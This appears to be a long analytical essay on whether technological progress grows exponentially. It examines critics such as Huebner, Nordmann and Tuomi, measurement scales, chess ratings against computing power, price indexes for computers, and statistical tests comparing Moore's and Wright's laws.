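The replies to Huebner were mostly about what he had counted. John Smart, who headed the institute behind the 2003 debate at Stanford, argued that innovation was becoming harder for people to see because more and more of it took place inside machines and software, where no historian would record it as an event. This is plausible, but no count of events could prove it wrong. Kurzweil told New Scientist that Huebner's list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. The same complaint applies to Kurzweil's own milestones, which are far fewer. In the same article, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler made the most useful suggestion, which was to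 track capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He noted that some of these had followed exponential trends and others had not.

By the US patent office's counts, patents to US residents had risen to about 500 per million people by 2019, above the 1915 peak of at most 430. The number of patents also depends on patent law and how companies use it, so neither the decline after 1915 nor the later rise is proof of a similar change in innovation.

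### One grandmother's lifetime

In *Singular Simplicity*, an article for a special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Nordmann (2008) concluded that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, and they less than his grandparents. Born in 1956, he had mainly seen the growth of computing and the arrival of the birth-control pill. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, antibiotics, most vaccines and the computer. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent during her lifetime.

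John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had reached a similar view in a discussion with Kurzweil. In *The Reality Club* (2002), with Forrest Sawyer, he wrote that progress affecting human life had been faster in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth. He still expected human-level AI to arrive eventually and revolutionize society. He thought it needed fundamental new ideas, which might take five years or 500, so for him the date did not depend on whether progress in general was accelerating.

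Nordmann's comparison is a little unfair because it sets about 80 years of his grandmother's life against 52 of his own. His choice of statistic also favours the earlier period. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 children die. Cutting that rate by 80 percent saves 160 of them, but cutting it by another 80 percent saves only 32 more. Medicine could improve at a constant percentage rate and its effect on daily life would still shrink, because there would be fewer deaths left to prevent. So Nordmann could be right about his grandmother even if Kurzweil is right about computing.

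Several readers commented on the online article in 2009. One, who signed as TomC, initially shared Nordmann's impression but decided it was wrong after listing the changes since about 1957, including pacemakers, container shipping, satellite navigation and the web. Another pointed out that the magazine's timeline of inventions could prove nothing because it depended on which inventions the author selected. That objection is fair, but it also applies to TomC's list. A long list of useful devices does not show that they changed life as much as antibiotics and electric light did.

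Nordmann also objected to extrapolation as such. His example was communication through brain-computer interfaces, which let people send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, four years later. Enthusiasts expected such communication to match the speed of speech by 2020. The rate would have passed ordinary speech (about 150 words a minute) around 2013 if it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, but would have reached only about 22 letters a minute by 2020 if it had kept adding 38 bits every four years. Two measurements are too few to show which curve the rate was following. Nordmann himself was doubtful because users had to concentrate very hard to send each bit, and he thought researchers would need to learn much more about the brain to change that.

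### The argument on SL4 in 2008

Hal had suggested that the growth of computing seemed to speed up because slow machines were missing from the chart. In January 1999, Billy Brown replied that he thought the fastest machines still curved upward, and that superexponential growth, if real, would be unmistakable once the data reached 2000 or so. Nine years later, people who followed AI closely were still arguing about whether growth was even exponential.

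One place they did so was SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and its consequences. On 29 January, McCabe (2008) posted *Singularity Objections* there, a collection of common objections with replies. McCabe wrote that, with very few exceptions, the past few centuries had seen exponential technological growth and a matching rise in living standards, and that not even the Second World War had slowed it. To the objection that Moore's law was slowing down, he answered that the number of transistors on a chip had kept growing as the law predicted into 2007 and 2008, and that engineers expected this to continue for at least another decade.

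McCabe gave no measurements for the claim about centuries, so it is hard to tell whether he meant a constant doubling time or just rapid growth. He was more careful about AI, arguing that the case for expecting it depended on growing processing power, better brain scanning and the possibility of evolving intelligent programs, not on Kurzweil's graphs. He also admitted that he knew of no industry-wide survey of progress in specialized AI software.

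Tuomi's paper was circulating among the same kind of readers. In March a post on the neighbouring ExI list, *An Abstract from Moore's Law by LIkka Tuomi*, reproduced his closing paragraph, in which he complains that retellings of Moore's law had smoothed over irregularities in the history and says that true innovation is not predictable.

On 29 July, Harvey Newstrom brought the paper to SL4 after another member recommended Wikipedia's charts of Moore's law. Newstrom preferred Tuomi's charts, which looked random to him, "with no upward trend or exponential curve". He accepted that technology was roughly getting faster all the time, but said it did so "in fits and starts" as new products appeared, with no predictable pattern.

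Newstrom misread some of the charts. One shows the percentage by which Intel's processors missed an exponential trend, and another shows the yearly percentage change in the price of memory. If growth were perfectly exponential, both would be flat lines, so the lack of an upward curve is no evidence against exponential growth. Tuomi's chart of transistor counts does rise, and he drew three exponential trends through it.

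McCabe and Newstrom also disagreed less than it seemed, because McCabe was writing about centuries and Newstrom about individual products. If a chipmaker released a new processor only every four years, each with four times as many transistors as the last, progress would come unevenly, but the number of transistors would still double every two years on average. Distinguishing that pattern from a real slowdown requires a long and recent series of data, but the latest processor in the passage Newstrom quoted was a Pentium 4 from July 2001.

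## How does the choice of metric change the shape of the curve?

Changing what the vertical axis measures can turn a straight line of progress into a curve, or a curve into a straight line. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the number grows exponentially and its logarithm grows linearly. Tuomi, Kurzweil and Huebner each argued from different measures, so no amount of data could have fully settled their disagreement. The choice of measure is still constrained, because "exponential" has no fixed meaning for many measures.

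### Scales with and without a true zero

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) distinguished several kinds of measurement by how the numbers can be changed without losing information. He was responding to a British committee that had spent seven years in the 1930s debating whether a sensation such as loudness can be measured, and was still divided at the end. The last column of the table applies Stevens's scheme to growth.

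| Scale | What the numbers show | Permitted changes | Example | Meaningful claims about growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which thing is which | Any relabelling that keeps things distinct | Numbers on football shirts | None |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that preserves the order | Hardness of minerals | Rising or falling |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiplying by a constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Linear |
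| Ratio | Equal ratios, from a true zero | Multiplying by a constant | Length, weight, counts | Linear or exponential |

Suppose a thermometer reads 1, 2, 4 and 8 degrees Celsius in four successive hours. The temperature seems to grow exponentially, doubling every hour. In Fahrenheit, the same readings are 33.8, 35.6, 39.2 and 46.4, which rise by 5, 10 and then 18 percent, so the growth looks superexponential. Percentage growth depends on where the scale puts its zero, which is a convention, so neither pattern is a fact about the weather. On both scales, each hourly gain is still twice the one before, and a steady rise of two degrees an hour would be linear.

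Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales, which have a true zero and equal units. Dollars, transistor counts and operations per second meet this standard, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart of them means a constant growth rate. Exam marks are less suitable because they count correct answers, and a score of zero doesn't mean that a pupil knows no mathematics.

Falmagne and Narens (1983) discuss the same idea for scientific laws, whose mathematical form should stay the same under any permitted change of scale. The formula for exponential growth meets this condition, since changing dollars to cents multiplies the starting value by 100 and leaves the growth rate unchanged. Narens (1981) adds that choosing a type of scale already involves an empirical assumption about the thing measured. For example, Kurzweil's claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade assumes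 that progress comes in equal units, but he never supplied such a unit.

Even a quantity with a true zero can be measured in more than one way. According to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2017), each new generation of chip-making technology cut the smallest length that manufacturers could reliably produce by 30 percent, which halved the area of the smallest feature. New generations arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s. Length and area both shrank exponentially, but the length took almost six years to halve and the area only three. Raising an exponentially growing quantity to a power leaves the growth exponential but changes the doubling time, so a doubling time applies only to the metric used to calculate it. Linear growth generally does not stay linear under the same change. For example, if the side of a square grows linearly, its area grows quadratically.

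Whether units are equal can also depend partly on agreement. The physicist Ernst Mach, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, noted that thermometer fluids expand at different and unevenly related rates, so equal steps on one thermometer are unequal steps on another. He thought there was no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people chose a standard. Realists about measurement disagree, but nobody has proposed a comparable standard for technology as a whole.

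### One chess program, four curves

Chess ratings are a good example because their scale has an exact definition. In the system that Arpad Elo devised, the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A can expect this share of the points, with a draw worth half a point to each:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Dividing A's share by B's gives A's odds:

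$$\frac{E_A}{1-E_A} = 10^{(R_A-R_B)/400}$$

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means a hundred to one. A lead of 100 points gives odds of about 1.8 to one, or an expected score of 64 percent. Since only the gap matters, adding 1,000 to every rating would not change the odds. Elo is an interval scale, so a player rated 2,800 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1,400.

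In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Edward Felten described a system equivalent to Elo, called ExpElo, which exponentiates each rating. If $S = 10^{R/400}$, where $R$ is a player's Elo rating, the odds that A beats B are $S_A/S_B$. Both systems make the same predictions, but a player who gains the same number of Elo points every year improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in ExpElo. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that the exponential scale also has a true zero, since a player of zero strength would lose every game.

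Extra computing power tends to add a roughly constant number of Elo points per doubling. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports 189 points from an eightfold increase, or 63 per doubling. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports 242 from a tenfold increase, or 73 per doubling. The table follows a hypothetical program that gains 60 points per doubling,

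$$R = R_0 + 60\log_2(C/C_0)$$

while its computing power $C$ doubles every two years.

| Year | Computing power | Elo rating | Odds against the original program | Share of points against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 2,120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 8 | 16 | 2,240 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 12 | 64 | 2,360 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 16 | 256 | 2,480 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 2,600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

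The rating rises by exactly 30 points a year. Computing power doubles every two years, the odds double about every four, and the share of points follows the upper half of an S-curve. A writer could accurately report any of the four columns.

Felten thought Elo was the natural choice. Chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. This is good evidence that nobody chose the scale to win the argument, but it shows only what players find convenient, not that each class is an equal step in skill. One of his readers, Sami Liedes, objected that the scale is ordinal because chess results only rank players, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. That goes too far, because the odds of one player beating another contain more information than a ranking does. It is harder to decide whether skill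 is the same thing as winning. If it is, an engine that never loses to a human is infinitely better at chess, which few people would say.

Both versions of the scale also have a ceiling. Felten imagined a program that makes a mistake on 1 percent of its moves, playing a perfect opponent in games of 50 moves per side. It errs about once every two games, so he assumed that it plays half its games perfectly and gets half the points in those. Even if it loses all the others, it scores 25 percent overall, which puts it less than 200 rating points behind its opponent. Near that level the rating has to flatten, however fast the hardware improves, even if the program's error rate keeps halving.

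### Components, speed and function

Component counts have a true zero, natural units and a long record. They capture how many parts a manufacturer can put on a chip, but leave out what the parts cost and what they do. Flamm separates the cost into two factors:

$$\text{cost per transistor} = \text{processing cost per area of good silicon} \times \text{area per transistor}$$

If the processing cost stays constant and a transistor's area halves every three years, the transistor becomes 21 percent cheaper each year. If the area halves every two years, it becomes almost 30 percent cheaper each year. If processing becomes more expensive, transistor counts can keep doubling while the savings shrink, so the count overstates progress.

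Transistor count can also understate progress, because better designs get more work out of each transistor. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) found that computing power grew faster between 1982 and 2001 than Moore's law implied. For the years after 1998, *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that processor performance grew more slowly than Moore's law.

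Speed is closer to what users want, but measured speed depends on the job. Coyle and Hampton used two kinds of score from a standard set of benchmark programs, one for how quickly a machine finishes a single task and one for how many tasks it finishes in a given time (throughput). The two are proportional for a chip with one processor core. After about 2005, as chips gained more cores, single-task scores grew more slowly, while throughput kept growing at its earlier pace for roughly another decade. During that decade, progress slowed for someone running one long calculation that could not be split up, but not for the owner of a busy web server.

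Price-performance does not count a bigger machine as better technology merely because someone paid more for it. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, generalizes this idea. A function is what a device does, and a functional performance metric is its output divided by an input, as in bits per second per dollar. For information technology, Koh and Magee chose three functions in 2006: storing, transporting and transforming information. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, describe the resulting six measures: storage per unit of volume, bandwidth and calculations per second, each with a counterpart based on cost. The storage series runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, a range that no count of components could cover.

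These metrics still apply when one device replaces another, but each compares only one output with one input. Bits per dollar, for instance, leaves out how long it takes to find a file, so a slow tape can score better than a fast disk. Magee also deliberately left out diffusion, the spread of a technology through society, while acknowledging the view that technologies don't noticeably affect the economy without it. A functional performance metric can therefore rise for years before most people benefit.

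### Operations per dollar and quality-adjusted prices

Nordhaus wanted a single series running from pencil and paper to the microprocessor. His unit of computing power is roughly a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80. For early calculators he used the time an addition takes. For later machines he drew on several formulas and benchmarks, including one from Hans Moravec that defines computing power as

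$$\frac{6+\log_2(\text{memory})+\frac{1}{2}(\text{word length})}{\frac{1}{8}(7\times\text{addition time}+\text{multiplication time})}$$

The numerator measures the information a machine handles in each operation. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. To calculate the cost, Nordhaus assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, 10 percent annual depreciation and a 10 percent real interest rate, and added operating costs.

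Linking so many measures could have let errors accumulate, so a colleague checked the result by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. Moravec's formula put the computer at 470 billion times the power of a person calculating by hand, and the linked index put it at 410 billion times. These figures are close, but the test covered only arithmetic and doesn't show whether the index is accurate for anything else.

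Ideally, the index would weight each task by its economic importance, but Nordhaus found almost no data on how people divided their computing among tasks. One benchmark for personal computers included a task few owners would run, a calculation in quantum chromodynamics, the physics of quarks. The choice of tasks affects the measured growth rate. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew by 86 percent a year on Nordhaus's measure but by 68 percent on WorldBench, a magazine's test for PCs. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 490-fold and 180-fold growth.

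Economists more often use quality-adjusted prices like those Tuomi cited, known as hedonic price indexes. A simple version fits an equation to the prices $p$ of many machines in many years:

$$\ln p = \alpha_t + \beta_1\ln(\text{speed}) + \beta_2\ln(\text{memory}) + \dots$$

The $\beta$ terms are the values of the features, and the change in $\alpha_t$ from one year to the next is the price change for a machine of constant quality. If doubling the memory normally adds 15 percent to the price, and this year's machine has twice the memory for the same money, its adjusted price has fallen by 13 percent. Almost all of the measured fall in price comes from this adjustment. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* discusses one data set in which the average PC, before adjustment, cost about as much in 2002 as in 1976.

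The hedonic method can include features that operations per dollar leaves out, such as disks and network connections, but it captures only the features in its equation. A US government equation from 1999 included clock speed, memory, disk size and speakers, but no direct test of performance. Clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, so such an equation could easily miss the gains from extra cores. Flamm found that a small set of chip characteristics explains 99 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, and argued that any hedonic equation for processors should include them.

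The two methods give very different answers. Between 1990 and 2004, the official price index for computers and peripherals fell by about 18 percent a year after inflation, which halves the price in a little under four years. Nordhaus's estimates of the cost of computing had a halving time of just over 14 months between 1990 and 2002. He thought the main reason for the gap was that computers increasingly did more than compute. For example, in late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer built around it cost $809.

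His own arithmetic suggests that this explains only a small part of the gap. If computation fell from all of a computer's price in 1965 to a quarter in 2005, excluding the other components changes the yearly price decline from 45 to 48 percent. Even if the whole shift had happened between 1990 and 2004, it would account for only about ten of the roughly forty percentage points in the yearly gap. Much of the remainder probably arises because the government prices features instead of performance. Such hedonic indexes are likely to understate progress in computation, while operations per dollar can overstate progress for buyers, who also pay for the rest of the computer.

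### Record holders and typical products

A series can follow the best product available at each date or an ordinary one. Nagy and colleagues kept only record-setting machines, those that beat every earlier machine. This is practical because historical data have gaps and record holders are easier to find than every product on the market. It also avoids the problem Hal saw in Moravec's chart, because it excludes weak machines.

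But a record can never fall, and the machine that sets it may cost far more than most people can afford. The fastest supercomputer in November 2006 had 131,072 processors, so part of its speed came from the number of processors. Nordhaus thought its makers had probably tuned it to the benchmark as well. He estimated that a supercomputer on sale in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per operation as a Dell PC from 2004.

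Counting every product can mislead in the opposite direction, as it did with the 18 versions of the Pentium II that Tuomi counted. Weighting products by sales would be better, but sales figures are often confidential. Even good benchmark data may not represent ordinary purchases. Coyle and Hampton warn that their data come mainly from high-end servers.

### Does exponential capacity bring exponential usefulness?

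People rarely want computing power for its own sake. In another Princeton CITP post from 2018, Felten wrote that computing power had improved roughly ten-billion-fold without making anyone ten billion times happier. He thought that turning computing power into things people care about had sharply diminishing returns. Health, he wrote, improved more like a savings account with 1 percent interest than like Moore's law, and exponential growth in computing had produced linear growth in chess ratings.

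These are two different claims, since a savings account at 1 percent still grows exponentially. Let $U$ be usefulness and $C$ computing power, doubling every $T$ years. If usefulness depends on the logarithm of computing power, it grows linearly:

$$U = b\log_2 C \quad\Rightarrow\quad U = U_0 + \frac{b}{T}\,t$$

If usefulness instead follows $U = C^a$, where $C$ is computing power, it grows exponentially with a doubling time of $T/a$, where $T$ is the doubling time of computing power. With $a = 0.1$ and computing power doubling every 18 months, usefulness doubles every 15 years. In both cases, each added unit of computing power increases usefulness by less than the one before.

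*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* finds that linear gains in performance required exponentially more computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. This favours measuring progress by the logarithm of computing power. The range of fields makes the evidence stronger than chess alone would, because the Elo ratings used in chess are already a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning. However, the paper measures performance, and a forecast that is twice as accurate may be worth more or less than twice as much to a farmer.

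Psychologists had a similar problem measuring sensation. In 1860 Gustav Fechner concluded that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, but he had to assume that every just noticeable difference is an equal step in sensation. Anyone who says that usefulness grows linearly has to make a similar assumption about what counts as an equal step in usefulness.

The main reply is that new uses appear at thresholds. A computer that decodes 12 frames per second is useless for watching a film that needs 24. At 24 frames it works, and at 48 it is hardly better. Each use therefore has diminishing returns, but the number of uses keeps growing. Nordhaus made a related point about his own index. When Kenneth Knight compared computers in 1966, he would not have thought to include quantum chromodynamics. In an ideal index, a task that nobody yet performs would enter at its reservation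 price, roughly the price at which the first buyer would want it. Nordhaus thought that an index based on today's tasks would show a faster fall in the cost of computing.

However, thresholds alone do not make usefulness grow exponentially. If each doubling of computing power opens one new use, and every use is worth the same, total usefulness rises linearly, one step per doubling. It grows exponentially only if the number or value of new uses increases by a constant factor with each doubling. Deciding between these possibilities would require a list of uses, including unsuccessful ones, with the computing power each required and its value to users.

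The number of users matters too. One of Felten's readers, Michael Morehouse, pointed out that people can copy a near-perfect chess program without limit. Felten replied that they had little reason to. That is fair for chess, but each additional copy of a good translation program can help somebody new. The program's total benefit could grow exponentially for years while its quality improved only linearly.

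### Choosing a metric

A useful metric should track a fixed function, such as storing a bit or carrying a message, so that the series can continue when new devices replace old ones. It should also have natural units and a true zero. Without them, whether growth looks linear or exponential may depend entirely on how the scale is defined.

The metric should also not have a ceiling that progress will soon reach. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so a program that goes from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent seems to be stalling, even though its error rate falls tenfold each time. The error rate is often the better measure if errors are what users care about.

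The record should be long enough to include several doublings and at least one change of device. This requirement often conflicts with the others. For example, addition has the longest record of any computing task, but it poorly represents what people now do with computers.

Finally, researchers should choose the metric before they see the data. If someone tries ten unrelated metrics, each with a one-in-ten chance of looking exponential by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent. Moore did well by this standard in 1965, when he named his metric and predicted its growth rate for the next ten years. Later writers who applied his law to processor speed and then to price-performance could already see how those series had behaved.

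## Can ten years of data tell an exponential from a straight line?

Ten years of data are usually enough to distinguish an exponential from a straight line if growth is fast, but not if it is slow. The ten yearly figures from 1999 to 2008 span nine years. A quantity that grows by 40 percent a year ends that span about 20.7 times as large as it began. Halfway through, a straight line between the first and last points is 2.4 times as high as the exponential, a gap large enough to see even in crude data. With growth of 2 percent a year, the line is only 0.4 percent higher there, which is less than the ordinary error in most measures of technology.

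| Growth per year | Growth over nine years | Height of the line above the exponential, halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2-fold | 0.4% |
| 5% | 1.6-fold | 2.4% |
| 10% | 2.4-fold | 9.3% |
| 20% | 5.2-fold | 36% |
| 40% | 20.7-fold | 138% |

If the quantity multiplies by $G$ over the whole period, the exponential stands at $\sqrt{G}$ halfway through and the line at $(1+G)/2$. For slow growth, their ratio is close to

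$$1+\frac{(\ln G)^2}{8}$$

Doubling the length of the record therefore makes the gap about four times as large. At 2 percent a year, it takes 43 years to open the gap that 10 percent growth opens in nine. (TFP grows at about 2 percent a year or less, which is one reason economists can still disagree about the shape of its curve.)

The noise in the data matters as much as the growth rate. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated both for the costs of 66 technologies. Primary aluminium became about 2 percent cheaper each year, with random yearly shocks of about 8 percent. If such shocks accumulate, a price with an exponential trend will typically be about 12 percent away from the smooth curve halfway through nine years, which is thirty times the gap between the curve and a straight line. Solar panels became about 10 percent cheaper each year, but their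 prices were also too noisy for nine years of data to distinguish the two. Transistors became about 40 percent cheaper each year, so the line is too high by a factor of almost five at the halfway point, while noise typically shifts the price by a factor of only 1.4.

### A test on more than a century of data

In 2011 Nagy and colleagues tested whether six measures of information technology had grown exponentially. Koh and Magee, who compiled the data, had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series. This method assumes a constant growth rate. It also assumes independent errors, meaning that one machine being ahead of the trend doesn't change the odds that the next one will be ahead. Nagy and colleagues found that neither assumption held.

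Using only the record-setting machines, they replaced the exponential with a flexible family of curves, based on work by the statisticians George Box and David Cox:

$$y(t) = \bigl(1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t)\bigr)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the level and the pace, and the shape parameter $\lambda$ sets the kind of growth. The formula gives a straight line when $\lambda = 1$ and becomes an exponential as $\lambda$ approaches 0. Values between 0 and 1 give growth faster than linear but slower than exponential. Values below 0 give superexponential growth, and $\lambda = -1$ gives the hyperbola $K/(t_c-t)$.

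The shape parameter $\lambda$ also determines how quickly the doubling time changes, at a rate of $\lambda\ln 2$ years per year. If $\lambda$ were −0.1, the doubling time would shrink by about 25 days each year. A technology whose performance now doubles every two years would reach a doubling time of zero, and infinite performance, in about 29 years.

The model also allows for errors that persist over time, because otherwise a long run of errors in the same direction can pass for a bend in the trend. The correlation between the errors at two dates $t$ and $t'$ is $e^{-|t-t'|/\rho}$, where $\rho$ is a number of years estimated from the data. If $\rho$ were five years, errors one year apart would have a correlation of 0.82 and errors ten years apart 0.14.

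Finally, they estimated $\lambda$ for each series, with a 95 percent confidence interval. The estimates were below 0 by a statistically significant amount for all six series, so the researchers could reject plain exponential growth ($\lambda = 0$) in favour of faster growth. Linear growth ($\lambda = 1$) was even further from the estimates.

They had much less success in identifying the faster curve. Besides the hyperbola, they tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a "two-piece" exponential, whose growth rate changes once, at a date that the fit selects. They compared the curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

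$$\text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

In this formula, $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of observations and $L$ is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. A lower score is better. With 30 observations, an extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data at least 5.5 times as probable.

The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. But the differences were too small to justify choosing one of the three models. The estimated dates at which the hyperbolas become infinite were also too uncertain to be useful.

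The choice of curve matters for Kurzweil's thesis because the growth rate would still have been rising between 1999 and 2008 on a double exponential or a hyperbola, but would have risen once and then stayed constant on a two-piece exponential with an early break. (Nordhaus, using his own index of computing, put a major break around the Second World War.) So the paper supports Kurzweil's claim that progress in information technology sped up over the long run, but not that it was still speeding up in his own time.

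Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, which makes them even less informative about a single recent decade. For example, a technology that doubled every ten years until 1945 and every two years afterwards would fail the test for a plain exponential, even though it grew at a constant rate from 1999 to 2008.

### Moore's law against Wright's law

A curve that fits past data well can still forecast badly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, therefore compared six rules by how well they would have predicted costs. They collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year in a series, they fitted every rule to the earlier data only, forecast the later years and measured the errors. This procedure, called hindcasting, produced 37,745 forecast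 errors.

One rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost $y$ falls by a constant percentage each year:

$$y = Be^{-mt}$$

Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. It makes cost depend on cumulative production $x$, the total number of units ever made:

$$y = Bx^{-w}$$

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. The other rules used production in a single year, a delayed version of Wright's law, or combinations of these variables.

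Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why this could happen. If cumulative production itself grows exponentially, as $x = Ae^{gt}$, then replacing $t$ in Moore's law gives Wright's law with

$$w = \frac{m}{g}$$

Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. The solar panel data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, by Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), are a clear example. The logarithm of the price fell by 0.121 a year and the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, so $w$ should be $0.121/0.318 \approx 0.381$. Fitting Wright's law directly gave 0.380, which means each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by about 23 percent.

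Under Moore's law, progress stays exponential as time passes, but under Wright's law it is exponential only as long as production grows exponentially. If manufacturers made the same number of solar panels every year, cumulative production would grow linearly, so under Wright's law the number of panels a dollar buys would grow in proportion to $t^{0.38}$, which is slower than linear.

It is hard to tell which law is closer to the truth because production rarely departs from its exponential path. Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with 51 technologies and again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and their test favoured it a little by assuming that forecasters knew future production. They also cite contrary evidence from Funk and Magee, who found significant improvements in technologies before much production experience had accumulated. War production should offer a better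 test because governments raised it suddenly. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that a study of the Second World War found that higher demand lowered costs, as Wright's law predicts, but that a simple exponential trend predicted about as well.

None of the six rules in the 2013 comparison assumed linear growth over time. Moore's law performed well, which is evidence that exponential forecasts are useful, but not that they are more accurate than linear ones. Partly because of the 2011 results, Nagy and colleagues thought Moore's law was a reasonable approximation only over short time spans.

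### How quickly forecasts go wrong

In the 2013 comparison, the square root of the logarithmic error started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 for each year ahead. With logarithms to base 10, a typical forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.4 after nine and 2.8 after twenty. If a quantity has been growing at 2 percent a year, linear and exponential forecasts nine years ahead differ by only a little over 1 percent, which is much less than the typical forecast error.

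Farmer and Lafond provided a simple explanation for the growing errors. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with a trend:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

In a random walk model, the cost changes each year by the usual amount $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$. Each year starts from the previous year's cost, so a shock shifts the whole future path. In an ordinary regression on time, the cost is expected to return to the same trend line after a shock. Hard drive prices look more like the random walk. Muehlhauser and Rieber describe how floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011 and interrupted about 30 years of exponential price declines. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat instead of dropping back to the old trend.

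Suppose a forecaster has $m$ yearly changes to learn from and looks $\tau$ years ahead. In units of the yearly noise, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ term represents future shocks, and $\tau^2/m$ represents the error in estimating the trend. The data for 1999 to 2008 contain nine yearly changes. A forecast from them for 2017 would typically be off by almost five times the yearly noise, or a factor of about two for solar panels. The true error is probably larger, because shocks in one year tended to continue into the next. Allowing for this roughly doubled the expected squared error.

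Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies and found that it predicted the size of its forecast errors well. Forecasts improved with longer histories, up to 16 years, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable. When they forecast more than eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. This is mild evidence against a general acceleration, but few series were long enough to test such distant forecasts.

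The sample is also biased because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power and crude oil. Their results therefore cannot show how common steady improvement is. They also warned that most of their series were much too short for the standard tests of whether shocks accumulate or fade. Many of these series were only 15 or 20 years long, so ten years of data would be even less adequate.

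### Start dates and breakpoints

The choice of start date can change the measured growth rate a lot. For about twenty years, manufacturers of DRAM, the main memory in most computers, introduced a chip with four times the capacity every three years. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote, capacity then doubled every two years from 1998 to 2006, but only once between 2006 and 2010. An analyst writing in 2010 could correctly report a doubling time of 1.8 years by starting in 1986, 2.4 years by starting in 1998, or four years by starting in 2006. Analysts can guard against this problem by showing the result for every reasonable start date.

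Breakpoints create a similar problem. The investor Steve Jurvetson warned Nagy and colleagues that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They responded by using a statistical procedure to choose the break in their two-piece exponentials. This removes human bias but still benefits from hindsight, because the procedure tries many dates and keeps the one that fits best. A significance test that ignores this search will find breaks too often. Nagy and colleagues also expected the two-piece curve to forecast poorly, because a trend that has changed once may well change again.

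Burg and Ausubel (2021) show in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* that several different growth curves can describe the same series. They counted the transistors per square millimetre on the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel made each year from 1959 to 2013. A two-piece exponential, with a doubling time of 17 months until the early 1970s and 33 months afterwards, scored −26 on the corrected Akaike criterion, which works much like the BIC. Two successive S-curves fitted better, with a score of −40, and six fitted better still, with a score of −46.

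The two versions differ most over short periods. In the version with six S-curves, density typically rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for three or more. One S-curve had its midpoint in 1999 and the next in 2008, so the decade would begin in the middle of one rise and end in the middle of another, with a lull between. In the two-piece version, the fitted line shows steady exponential growth over the same decade, though every observation since 1999 lies well above it.

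Burg and Ausubel concluded that their results cast doubt on exponential growth. The results count against a single constant rate, but the case for six separate waves is weaker. Each S-curve has three parameters, so six curves require fitting 18 parameters to at most 55 yearly observations. The Akaike criterion penalizes extra parameters, but it does not replace testing the model's forecasts against data not used to fit it.

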